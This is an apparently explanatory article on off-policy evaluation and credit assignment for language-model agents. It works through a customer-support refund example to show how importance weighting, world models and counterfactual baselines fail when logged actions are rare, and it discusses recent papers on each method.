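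Published figures can be far worse, especially when the weights multiply over successive decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a 2026 study of stroke treatment, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 for 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and cites a common rule of thumb that it should be at least 10%. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), an unmodified language model's treatment choices had an effective sample size of 2.1 out of 500 patient histories.

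A high effective sample size can also be misleading. Suppose the shop considers raising the refund rate from 1% to 5%. Refunds have a weight of 5 and store credit offers a weight of 0.96, which gives an effective sample size of about 8,600. The shop can predict overall satisfaction under the new policy very precisely, since 95% of customers would still get store credit. But it knows no more about refunds than before, because the log contains only 100 of them.

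### When the propensity is zero

With a top-p filter or greedy decoding, the agent may never offer a refund. Plain weighting then treats the missing outcomes as zeros. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) prove that plain weighting underestimates the target policy's value by exactly the reward that policy would earn from the actions missing from the log. Self-normalising can make the problem worse when software uses the estimate to search for a policy. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that moving probability away from the logged actions shrinks the total weight in the denominator, so the estimate can rise without any evidence that the new actions are good.

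Any estimate for such actions has to rely on an assumption. One option is to compare cases near a decision boundary. Suppose the agent always offers a refund when a parcel is more than ten days late and store credit otherwise. Customers whose parcels are slightly under or over ten days late are probably much alike, so comparing them is almost as good as an experiment. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this idea to policies with many actions and features. For each case, its method calculates how often the logging policy would choose each action in slightly different cases, and compares outcomes wherever two actions both occur.

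The comparison assumes that average outcomes don't jump at the boundary. To evaluate any policy, Narita and colleagues also assume that the difference in average reward between two actions is the same for everyone. Without this second assumption, the estimate applies only to customers near the boundary, which may be enough if the shop just wants to move the threshold from ten days to nine. They applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide who got a coupon, and estimated that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. The method doesn't work for an agent that offers everyone store credit, because its log has no such boundary.

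Users' behaviour can be random even when the policy isn't. Tanaka and colleagues consider systems that show a ranked list, such as search results. Even if the system always shows the same list, some users click on the first item and others on the third. The method weights each click by the item's click probability under the new policy divided by its click probability under the old one. If an item has a 20% chance of a click under the old ranking and 48% under the new one, its weight is 2.4. The estimate has no systematic error if every item that could get clicks under the new policy could also get them under the old one, and if what users do after clicking doesn't depend on the other items in the list. The analyst usually has to estimate the click probabilities as well. This could work for a support agent that presented a refund and store credit together, in a fixed order, but not for one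 that never mentioned refunds.

A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single number. If the shop knows only that satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, the value of an untried refund could be anything in that range. *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) narrows the range by assuming that average outcomes change gradually from one situation to the next. Suppose the agent sometimes refunds orders of up to $50 but never larger ones, and refunds satisfy 70% of customers at $50. If satisfaction can change by at most 0.2 percentage points per dollar, refunds on $100 orders would satisfy between 60% and 80% of customers.

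In one test, Khan and colleagues used records of the news articles Yahoo showed visitors and which ones they clicked. They considered policies that, in 4.3% to 16.8% of the records, would show some visitors articles the logging policy never showed them. With a fairly strict limit on how fast outcomes could change, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than without one. Data from situations where the agent tried both actions can show that such a limit is wrong, but there is no way to confirm from the data that it holds elsewhere. The method also needs a lot of data when a situation has many features, as a customer's written complaint does.

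Other recent work tries to estimate different policies from deterministic logs without changing the policy that serves users. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) addresses advertising auctions, in which the highest bidder always wins. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other domains, even for entirely new actions. A shop might use another shop's refund data, but it would have to assume that both shops' customers react alike.

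### Evaluating whole replies

So far the agent has chosen between two offers. If the action is instead an entire reply, the weight becomes a ratio of whole-text probabilities, each the product of hundreds of token probabilities. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tests how well off-policy evaluation works in that setting.

Landesberg and Narayan took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and kept the 4,961 for which they had usable probabilities. Five language-model policies answered each prompt. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-5 scored every answer, and they treated its scores as the truth. A model about 16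 times cheaper also scored every answer, and they used a sample of GPT-5's scores to calibrate the cheaper model's scores. They compared 13 estimators by how often each ranked a pair of policies correctly, averaging over different amounts of data.

Self-normalised weighting of the logged answers ranked only 38% of pairs correctly, while chance would give about 50%. For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was below 1%. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them depend on the cheap judge's scores. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%, but still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly. The best method used no weights. It generated fresh answers from each policy, scored them with the calibrated judge, and ranked 94% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust estimate that combined fresh answers with the log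 did no better.

Smoothing can raise the effective sample size without adding information. In the refund example, if the shop gave all 10,000 records a weight of 1, the effective sample size would reach its maximum of 10,000. But the estimate would be about 0.601, which is the value of the old policy.

Landesberg and Narayan explain their result with a lower bound on the standard error of any weighted estimate. Let $T$ be a set of answers typical of the target policy, which the target policy produces with probability $\alpha$ and the logging policy with probability $\beta$. Then

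$$\text{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_T\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the smallest amount of noise in the outcomes within $T$, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their answers within $T$. In the refund example, $T$ contains only the refund, so $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\chi^2$ is 0. The bound is then 0.458/√100, which is the familiar 0.046.

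For the benchmark they chose $T$ so that $\alpha$ was 0.9, and they recommend weighting only if $\beta$ is at least 0.7. For the three different policies, $\beta$ was between 0.19 and 0.49, and they calculated that poor overlap inflated the standard error 24 to 61 times. Most of this inflation must come from the mismatch within $T$, because the factor $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is only 1.3 to 2.1 for these policies, although they emphasize that the logging policy rarely produces the answers typical of the target policy. The policy with the best coverage, at 49%, had the largest inflation, so it isn't enough for the log to contain answers of the right general kind.

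The policy that differed only in its random seed had an effective sample size of 26%. It should have been 100%, because the same model assigns the same probability to the same text, which makes every weight 1. Landesberg and Narayan had obtained the probabilities by passing finished answers back through the model. They suspect that errors came from differences in how the text was split into tokens, along with rounding and other variation in the serving software. Small errors in each token's probability can have a large effect because they multiply across the answer. As a rough illustration, independent errors of about 7% per token over a 300-token answer would reduce the effective sample size to about 26%. Landesberg and Narayan can't cleanly separate the effect of these errors from that of poor overlap.

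These results count against using old logs to judge a new writing style, but less so against using them for the refund question. Landesberg and Narayan note that weighting may still work for short outputs, nearly identical policies and choices between tools. It may therefore also work for an agent that picks its offer in a single recorded step. Scoring fresh answers is less useful to the shop, because a model can only guess how a customer would have reacted to a refund.

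### Comparing meanings instead of probabilities

Many commercial models don't let outsiders compute the probability of a given reply. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, propose a method that needs no such probabilities. It uses replies from an old model with human ratings, replies from a new model without ratings, and an automatic judge that scores both. The estimate is the judge's average score for the new replies plus a correction for the judge's errors:

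$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g(z_i)-\hat g(z_i)\big).$$

Here $\tilde z_j$ is a new prompt and reply, $z_i$ an old one, $g$ the human rating and $\hat g$ the judge's score. The estimate has the same structure as the doubly robust one, but its weights come from similarity in meaning. The method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and chooses the weights that make the old replies resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the least total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other. In the simplest version, each new reply's share of the weight goes to the most similar old reply, so an old reply that is the closest match for many new ones gets a large weight.

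Xiang and colleagues tested this on two collections of human preferences, trying to predict how often people would prefer a given model's replies to those of its competitors. Their method had the lowest average error in all eight comparisons, which covered two models or mixtures of models per collection and two ways of combining small judges. With GPT-4 as the new model and judges that voted by majority, its error was 0.029, compared with 0.124 for the next best method. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, had an error of 0.153 as the sole judge. The results on one collection varied a lot between the ten repetitions. The competing weighted methods also had to estimate their probability ratios with a classifier, so the tests don't show how the method compares with weighting by accurately recorded propensities.

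The method still needs overlap in meaning, though not in exact wording, and it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar texts. If the embeddings vary in many independent ways, the guaranteed accuracy improves slowly with more rated replies. With five such dimensions, halving the part of the error bound that depends on them takes 32 times as many rated replies. The similarity assumption is also risky for the support agent. "We have issued a refund" and "We have issued store credit" may have similar embeddings, but customers may react to them quite differently. If the log contains no refunds, the correction for refund replies would come from store credit replies that are only similar in wording.

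Xiang and colleagues restrict the method to single exchanges. For agents that act over several steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also avoids probability ratios. It trains a model of the environment on the log and runs the target policy in that model. The prediction for a rare action depends on how well the model has learned, from the few cases in the log, what usually follows that action.

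## Why a single deviation says little about a sustained change

The refund example has one decision per conversation, so the shop only has to predict how customers would respond if the agent made the same offer more often. Most agents make several decisions, and each one can change the situation the agent faces in the next. If the agent deviates once and then returns to its usual behaviour, the outcome reflects the advantage of that action under the old policy. A new policy would also change what comes before and after the action, and the action may then have a very different effect.

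Suppose the agent now makes two decisions in each conversation, first whether to ask for the customer's bank details and later whether to offer store credit or a refund. Normally it offers credit without asking, which satisfies 60% of customers. Asking and then offering credit wastes the customer's time, and offering a refund without the details delays the payment, so each satisfies only 50%. Asking and then offering a refund satisfies 80%. (These rates are separate from those in the one-decision example.) At each decision, the agent makes the unusual choice with 1% probability, whatever it did earlier.

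| Asks for bank details | Offer | Expected number in 10,000 | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Store credit | 9,801 | 60% |
| Yes | Store credit | 99 | 50% |
| No | Refund | 99 | 50% |
| Yes | Refund | 1 | 80% |

About 198 conversations contain exactly one deviation, which is enough to suggest fairly strongly that deviating does harm. The better policy appears in about one conversation, and there is a 37% chance that it appears in none. An analyst who judged the two changes separately would reject both and miss a policy that would raise satisfaction by 20 percentage points.

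### The performance difference lemma

A formula from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, shows where this reasoning goes wrong. Their version gives later rewards less weight, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to language models, which write replies of finite length and whose later rewards count in full. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy, here its satisfaction rate. For a task with $T$ decisions, the performance difference lemma is

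$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\pi_1}\big[\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi_0}(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The advantages are those of the old policy, $\pi_0$, but the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the situations and actions that occur under the new one, $\pi_1$.

In the example, the old policy satisfies 59.8% of customers overall. It satisfies only 50.3% of those it has asked for bank details, because it will almost certainly offer them credit. Asking therefore has an advantage of 0.503 − 0.598 = −0.095. Once the agent has asked, a refund has an advantage of 0.800 − 0.503 = +0.297. The two advantages add up to 0.202, which is how much better the new policy is. The 0.503 cancels out, and the proof of the lemma relies on the same cancellation at every step.

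In 99% of the logged situations, the agent makes its offer without having asked for bank details, and a refund then has an advantage of −0.099. Averaged over the whole log, a refund has an advantage of −0.095. Adding the −0.095 for asking for bank details gives −0.190, which predicts a satisfaction rate of 41% for a policy that would achieve 80%.

Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". They show that averaging over the logged situations works if the policy changes only slightly, because the error shrinks with the square of the change. But a slight change can make results worse even when a larger one would improve them. If the agent makes the unusual choice with probability $p$ at both decisions, its satisfaction rate is $0.6-0.2p+0.4p^2$. This falls to 57.5% when $p$ reaches 25% and doesn't get back to 60% until $p$ is 50%. A shop that raised $p$ gradually and stopped when results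 got worse would never find the better policy.

In longer tasks, a good policy can be almost impossible to discover. Kakade and Langford describe a corridor of 50 positions in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, no action looks better than any other. They propose starting the agent in a wide range of situations, including ones it would rarely reach by itself. This is easy in a simulator, but a shop can't start its agent halfway through a conversation with a real customer.

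Another approach accounts for combinations of changes explicitly. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (Tang, Valko and Munos, 2020) breaks the difference between two policies into a term for single changes, a term for pairs, and so on. In the example, the single changes contribute −0.190 and the pair contributes +0.392, which again gives 0.202. However, estimating the pair term from the log gives a weight of 99 × 99 = 9,801 to any conversation that contains both deviations, so one customer's reaction could decide the result. Tang and colleagues note that adding more terms makes the approximation closer but can also make it noisier.

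Developers who train language models usually keep only the single-change term. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the common token-by-token training objective leaves out the products of changes at different tokens, an omission that is reasonable while the new policy stays close to the old one. How close it must stay depends on the task's length. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the classical error bounds grow with the square of the length, so they are too loose to guarantee anything for long tasks.

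### Weighting whole sequences

Inverse propensity weighting can handle combinations without any approximation. The weight of a conversation is the product of the probability ratios for all its decisions:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

In the example, a conversation with both deviations has a weight of 100 × 100 = 10,000, and every other conversation has a weight of 0. The estimate is right on average, but with 10,000 conversations its standard error is 0.89, which is too large to be useful for a rate between 0 and 1. The problem gets worse with each further decision, because three specific deviations in a row occur once in a million conversations, and five occur once in ten billion.

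Even a modest change of policy becomes hard to evaluate when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose the shop again considers going from 1% to 5%, but now for the unusual choice at every decision. The effective sample size of a 10,000-conversation log then shrinks quickly with the length of the conversation:

| Decisions per conversation | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,600 |
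| 10 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 500 |
| 50 | 6 |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential growth in variance the "curse of horizon". Self-normalising often reduces the variance but generally doesn't stop the exponential growth. Weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it also helps, but not if the only reward comes at the end, as when a customer leaves satisfied or dissatisfied.

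Logs from language-model agents can be far worse than the table suggests. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, the weights of whole task attempts spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One doubly robust estimate reached about $6\times10^{20}$, although the true score could not exceed 1. The weights were partly artificial. The logged agents used greedy decoding, which left no random choices to weight, so the researchers used the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each action instead. Sometimes the model hadn't chosen the action in the log. For example, when one agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." while it was already there, the harness replaced this invalid command with "go to cabinet 1".

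### Weighting situations instead

Liu and colleagues avoid the long product by asking how often each policy visits a situation, regardless of how it got there. Let $d_0(s)$ and $d_1(s)$ be the shares of time that the logging and target policies spend in situation $s$. The average reward of the target policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{d_1(s)}{d_0(s)}\,\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\,r(s,a)\right].$$

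Each record now has one ratio for the situation and one for the action, however long the task is.

They illustrate this with an agent that moves around a circle. Suppose the logging policy moves clockwise 90% of the time and the target policy moves counterclockwise 90% of the time. Both visit every position equally often, so the ratio of their visit frequencies is always 1. A counterclockwise step has a weight of 9 and a clockwise step 1/9. If the analyst instead multiplied these step weights along the whole route, the average square of the product would grow about eightfold with every step.

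Usually nobody knows the ratio for situations, $w(s)=d_1(s)/d_0(s)$, because the target policy has never run. Liu and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition. For tasks that continue indefinitely, the correct ratios satisfy

$$w(s')=\mathbb{E}\left[w(s)\,\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\;\middle|\;s'\right],$$

where the average is over all logged steps that lead into situation $s'$. The log rarely contains enough steps into the same situation to check this directly. Their method therefore searches for the ratios that come closest to satisfying the condition, while a second search looks for the combination of situations in which they violate it most.

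The method requires the next situation to depend only on the current situation and action. The logging policy must visit every situation that matters, and the target policy must settle into a single long-run pattern of visits (a version with discounted rewards relaxes this last requirement). In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 situations, the method was almost as accurate as running the target policy itself. It improved as the logged sequences got longer, while the standard weighting methods got worse. It also consistently beat them in a traffic-light simulation. The taxi task did not test a radical change, because the two policies came from the same training run, one after 950 rounds and the other after 1,000.

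Weighting situations helps only when different routes lead to the same situation. A language model's context usually contains the whole conversation so far, so only one route leads to each situation, and the situation's ratio is the product of all the earlier ratios. In the two-decision example, "has asked for bank details" has a weight of 100, the refund multiplies it by another 100, and the total is still 10,000. To benefit, the shop would have to summarise conversations, for instance by the customer's mood and the options still open, and show that the summary omits nothing that affects what happens next.

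Later work has built on the idea but still depends on coverage. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) uses such ratios to learn advantages from logs. Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, prove that the variance of any estimator without systematic error can grow in inverse proportion to the frequency of the least-visited situation. Learning about a rare situation therefore still takes a lot of data, even when the estimator no longer multiplies ratios along the whole sequence.

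### Accepting some bias

Farias and colleagues respond by settling for an approximation. They study experiments in which a company randomly applies a change to some customers, and each customer affects what is left for the next. For example, if a discount persuades someone to book a holiday home, later customers can't book it. Comparing bookings with and without the discount ignores this effect. Suppose there is one home, customers arrive at the same rate as guests leave, half of customers book if the home is free, and the discount raises this to 60%. By their formula, the simple comparison overstates by about half the benefit of giving everyone the discount.

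Their estimator compares action values instead of immediate outcomes, so it counts the bookings that each discount prevents later. It averages these differences over the situations that arose during the experiment. In the holiday-home example, its error is about 3% of the true effect. The error is small because the discount only slightly changes which situations arise. In a city-scale ride-hailing simulation, the estimator had a much lower squared error than the simple comparison and several off-policy methods.

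For the support agent, this method amounts to averaging the effects of single changes over the logged situations, which fails when deviations are rare. With a deviation rate of 1%, it estimates that making both changes would lower satisfaction by 19 percentage points, when they would actually raise it by 20. If the agent made each choice half the time, as in an ordinary randomized experiment, the same calculation would give a gain of exactly 20 points. Refunds would then follow a request for bank details half the time, so the log would cover the situations that the new policy creates. The exact match is special to tasks with two decisions, but the example shows that a low deviation rate can reverse the sign of an estimate as well as make it noisy.

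### Learned world models

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes ADWM, a method that runs the new policy in a learned simulation, or world model, where it can reach situations the old policy seldom visited. ADWM converts each text observation into 64 numbers. A diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a prediction, uses the history and the agent's latest action to generate the numbers for the next observation. An adapter translates these numbers into a form the agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats for up to 30 steps. ADWM also steers the predictions towards situations in which the agent's subsequent actions would be likely.

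The researchers tested ADWM on question answering and on simulated science experiments, household chores and shopping. They trained each world model on 256 to 744 task attempts by other agents, of which only 3.5% to 12.5% succeeded. To get policies of varying quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then compared ADWM's ranking of these policies with their real results, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. ADWM scored between 0.67 and 0.90 in six comparisons, averaging 0.82. Self-normalised weighting averaged 0.48 and plain weighting −0.61.

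This evidence is weaker than it seems. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five policies, and for one of them the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The task was also easy, since an agent that acts randomly more often usually does worse. A rival method originally used a formula that automatically gave lower values as the share of random actions rose. Until the researchers corrected the formula, the method scored about 0.9 in every comparison, whatever it had learned about the agents.

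ADWM's estimates were also much too high. In one household comparison, the agent's real success rate fell from 25% with no random actions to 0% with only random actions, while ADWM's estimate fell only from 79% to 78%. For the shopping agent without random actions, the estimate was 48% and the real score was 7%. The researchers gave successful attempts five times the usual weight in training, and the published algorithm takes the highest score reached at any point in a simulated run. Both choices may have contributed to the overestimates. A shop could not use these estimates to predict how many customers a new policy would satisfy.

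*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a companion to the performance difference lemma that helps explain how a model's errors enter such estimates. It expresses the difference in one policy's value between two environments as a sum of errors at each step. If one environment is real and the other is learned, the errors that matter are in situations the new policy reaches, which the log may hardly cover. ADWM generates each observation as a whole, so an early mistake in one word can't spoil the rest of that observation, but a wrong observation can still cause errors at every later step. The researchers give no bound on the total error.

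The usual checks during training also don't reveal whether the estimates are good. The researchers found no consistent relation between a world model's prediction errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its policy estimates. On the shopping task, halving the 64 numbers to 32 completely reversed the ranking. In one household comparison, repeating the simulation with different random seeds gave scores from −0.50 to 1.00, although averaging the estimates across seeds gave a score of 0.80.

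A world model trained on the support agent's log could make the same error as an analyst. A model in which each change lowers satisfaction by ten points would fit all but about one of the 10,000 conversations. It would predict a 40% satisfaction rate for the policy that makes both changes, half the true figure. The researchers suggest using ADWM to rank policies, then testing the highest-ranked ones, or those hardest to tell apart, in the real environment. With this model, the shop would rank its best policy last and probably never test it.

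## Working out which decision caused the outcome

A customer's reaction is a single result, however many decisions led up to it. Suppose the support agent takes 40 steps to deal with a late parcel, such as looking up the order, reading the courier's messages and checking the shop's rules. At step 30 it deviates from policy for the only time, by offering a refund instead of store credit, and the customer ends the conversation satisfied. The refund may have satisfied the customer, but so may any of the other 39 steps, or the customer may have been easy to please. Working out how much each step contributed is called credit assignment.

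As in the one-decision example, refunds satisfy 70% of customers and store credit satisfies 60%, so the refund's advantage is 0.099. A good method would score the refund close to 0.099 and the routine steps close to zero.

### The same score for every step

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, does not separate the steps at all. It runs the same task $G$ times and scores each run by how far its reward $R_i$ lies above the group's average:

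$$\hat A_i = R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j.$$

Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a run gets the same score, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring runs more likely and those of low-scoring runs less likely.

Suppose the shop's developers run the complaint ten times with a simulated customer. The agent gives the refund in one run, and five of the other nine end with a satisfied customer. If the refund run also succeeds, each of its 40 steps gets a score of +0.4, which is four times the refund's true advantage. If it fails, as 30% of refund runs do, each step gets −0.5, so the refund is scored as harmful even though its true advantage is positive.

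Over many groups, these errors mostly cancel. The refund's average score would be about 0.09, and the routine steps would average roughly zero because they occur in both good and bad runs. But that takes many refunds, and averaging never removes the error when two actions always occur together. If the agent writes an unusually warm apology whenever it offers a refund, and at no other time, the apology and the refund will always have identical scores.

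Longer tasks make the noise worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and finds that one score per run works reasonably well when the model writes a single answer. Agents often take 10 to 100 turns or more, and a single score then penalizes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and the dozens of correct actions after it equally. For a task with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail result, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than for a single answer.

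### Counterfactual baselines for teams

A counterfactual method estimates what the result would have been if one action had been different and everything else had stayed the same. An early version for teams, called difference rewards, replaces one agent's action with a default action and measures how much the team's reward falls. This usually requires a simulator, and someone has to choose the default.

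Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with a method called COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the return $Q(s,\mathbf a)$ for any combination $\mathbf a$ of the agents' actions. COMA then compares agent $i$'s action with the average over everything that agent might have done, holding its teammates' actions $\mathbf a^{-i}$ fixed:

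$$\mathrm{Adv}^{i}(s,\mathbf a)=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}\pi^{i}(a'\mid o^{i})\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf a^{-i},a')\big).$$

Here $o^i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far.

Suppose a second agent chooses express courier for the late parcel half the time, without seeing the offer. The satisfaction rates still average 60% for store credit and 70% for refunds.

| Offer | Parcel sent by express | Parcel sent by ordinary post |
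|---|---|---|
| Store credit | 85% | 35% |
| Refund | 95% | 45% |

With an express parcel, COMA's baseline is 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.851, so a refund scores 0.95 − 0.851 = 0.099. With ordinary post, the baseline is 0.351 and a refund also scores 0.099. If COMA used the overall average of 0.601 as its baseline, store credit would score +0.249 with an express parcel and −0.251 with ordinary post, a difference due entirely to the other agent's choice.

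The baseline suits rare actions because it consists almost entirely of the usual action's value. In tests on a combat game, COMA significantly improved average performance over other methods that trained a critic alongside the agents' policies. But the critic still has to learn the value of a refund from about 100 examples, only about 50 of which involve an express parcel, and the formula cannot correct the error if the critic learns the wrong value.

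### Reasoning backwards from the outcome

Another approach starts from the outcome and asks which action probably came before it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define $h_k(a \mid s,y)$ as the probability that the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, given that it reached situation $y$ after $k$ steps. Dividing by the propensity shows how relevant the action was. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching $y$, and a higher ratio means that it made $y$ more likely. Without discounting, the action value is

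$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 1}\frac{h_k(a\mid s,S_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,R_k\Big].$$

The average covers all runs of the policy, including those in which the agent did something else. In the refund example, 6,010 of the 10,000 customers end up satisfied, and 70 of these received a refund. The hindsight probability of a refund is therefore 70/6,010, or 1.165%, and the ratio is 1.165. Counting each satisfied customer as 1.165 gives an estimated value for a refund of 6,010 × 1.165 / 10,000 = 0.70.

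The store credit conversations have not helped to evaluate refunds. The ratio comes from the same 70 satisfied refund customers, and the 6,010 cancels out of the calculation, leaving exactly the plain inverse propensity estimate, with the same standard error of 0.083. The method can improve on this only if a model can learn the hindsight probabilities from fewer examples than it would need to learn the action values directly.

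In some tasks, an agent can learn about a rare action from runs that didn't take it. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a chain of states in which one action jumped straight to the goal and the other moved one state along. They estimated the advantage of the shortcut from 1,000 runs of a fixed policy. As the shortcut became rarer, ordinary estimates got worse, while estimates from their hindsight method stayed larger and more accurate. The hindsight method could also use runs that took the long path, because they ended at the same goal. It only works if the policy has a nonzero probability of taking the shortcut, because it divides by that probability.

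### Taking luck out of the baseline

An outcome can depend partly on things the decision did not affect, and some of these become known only afterwards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. A method that rewards everything Alice did would reinforce her mistakes. Nobody could have accounted for Megan's skill before the game, but it is reasonable to do so afterwards, because Alice's play did not cause it.

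Their method puts such information, $\Phi$, into the baseline:

$$\text{score}=G-V(s,\Phi),$$

where $G$ is the return after the action and $V(s,\Phi)$ is the average return for runs with the same situation and the same later information. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the resulting training update has no systematic error if $\Phi$ is independent of the action, given the situation. The average squared score is also no larger than with an ordinary baseline.

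In the refund example, $\Phi$ could be whether the parcel went by express. Refund outcomes have a variance of 0.21, which falls to about 0.15 once the baseline accounts for this. The shop would therefore need about 30% fewer refunds for the same precision, but the agent would still have to make some refund offers for the method to provide any information about them.

The independence condition is easy to break. Suppose $\Phi$ includes the customer's last message, and everyone who gets a refund writes "thanks for the money". The baseline for those conversations is then 0.70, the average result of a refund, so refunds score zero on average. Mesnard and colleagues call this "a form of learned helplessness", because the agent attributes everything to chance.

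A much weaker clue can also be harmful when the action is rare. If a phrase occurs in half of refund conversations but only 0.5% of the others, the probability of a refund is about 50% when the phrase is present, compared with 1% overall. If the phrase is otherwise unrelated to satisfaction, the baseline for conversations containing it becomes 0.65, and refunds in those conversations score only 0.05. The phrase occurs in just 1% of all conversations, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

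To prevent leaks, Mesnard and colleagues train a second network to predict the action from $\Phi$, and penalize $\Phi$ when it helps the prediction. They tested the method on a task in which the agent must pick up a key, collect apples of randomly varying value, and then open a door for a small reward. An ordinary method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while theirs quickly and consistently learned to do so. But in a simpler task with very little randomness, their method did worse than the ordinary one, because some information about the action still leaked into the baseline.

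### Crediting rewards instead of situations

Hindsight credit assignment has a weakness that matters for language-model agents. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, the method becomes equivalent to REINFORCE, a basic and very noisy method that credits each action with all the reward that follows it. A language model's context usually contains the whole conversation, so any later situation reveals whether the agent offered a refund. The hindsight probability is then 1 in conversations with a refund and 0 in all others. The ratios are therefore 100 and 0, the same as the inverse propensity weights.

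Their method, COCOA, asks instead how much an action contributed to a rewarding outcome $u$, such as a satisfied customer:

$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{p^{\pi}(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1.$$

For a satisfied customer, this coefficient is +0.165 for a refund and −0.002 for store credit. The training update has no systematic error if the coefficients are correct and $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward. In a simplified setting, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the less information $u$ contains about earlier actions, the less noisy the update. In their own version of the key-and-door task, COCOA kept working as the distance between the key and the door grew, while the other methods got worse.

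Because refunds are rare, their estimated coefficient is still imprecise. It depends on the number of satisfied refund customers, which typically differs from 70 by about eight, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.30.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that COCOA can be noisy even when its coefficients are perfect, because it doesn't apply them to the reward that immediately follows an action. In a one-step test with two equally likely actions, applying them to that reward as well reduced the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11. The improved method still needs an accurate hindsight model, which is hard to maintain because the right probabilities change whenever the policy does. One remedy is to start from the policy's own probabilities and learn only a correction to them. The model then gives a rare action,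 such as a refund, no credit for the outcome until it has been trained on enough refunds to learn a correction. Ramesh and colleagues also find that ordinary methods remain preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action.

### Rerunning from the decision

All these methods estimate the result of a different action without trying it. When the task consists of text, developers can often go back and try it. *VinePPO* (2024) points out that few reinforcement learning settings allow a restart from an intermediate point, but that text generation does. Its method runs the model several times from the points just before and just after a step, and compares the average results:

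$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

For the refund, the two averages would approach 0.700 and 0.601. With 500 runs from each point, the difference would have a standard error of 0.03. The method doesn't depend on propensity, because one refund can start 500 runs. With live customers and a 1% refund rate, collecting 500 refunds would take about 50,000 conversations. The method does require many extra runs, especially if developers want to examine all 40 steps.

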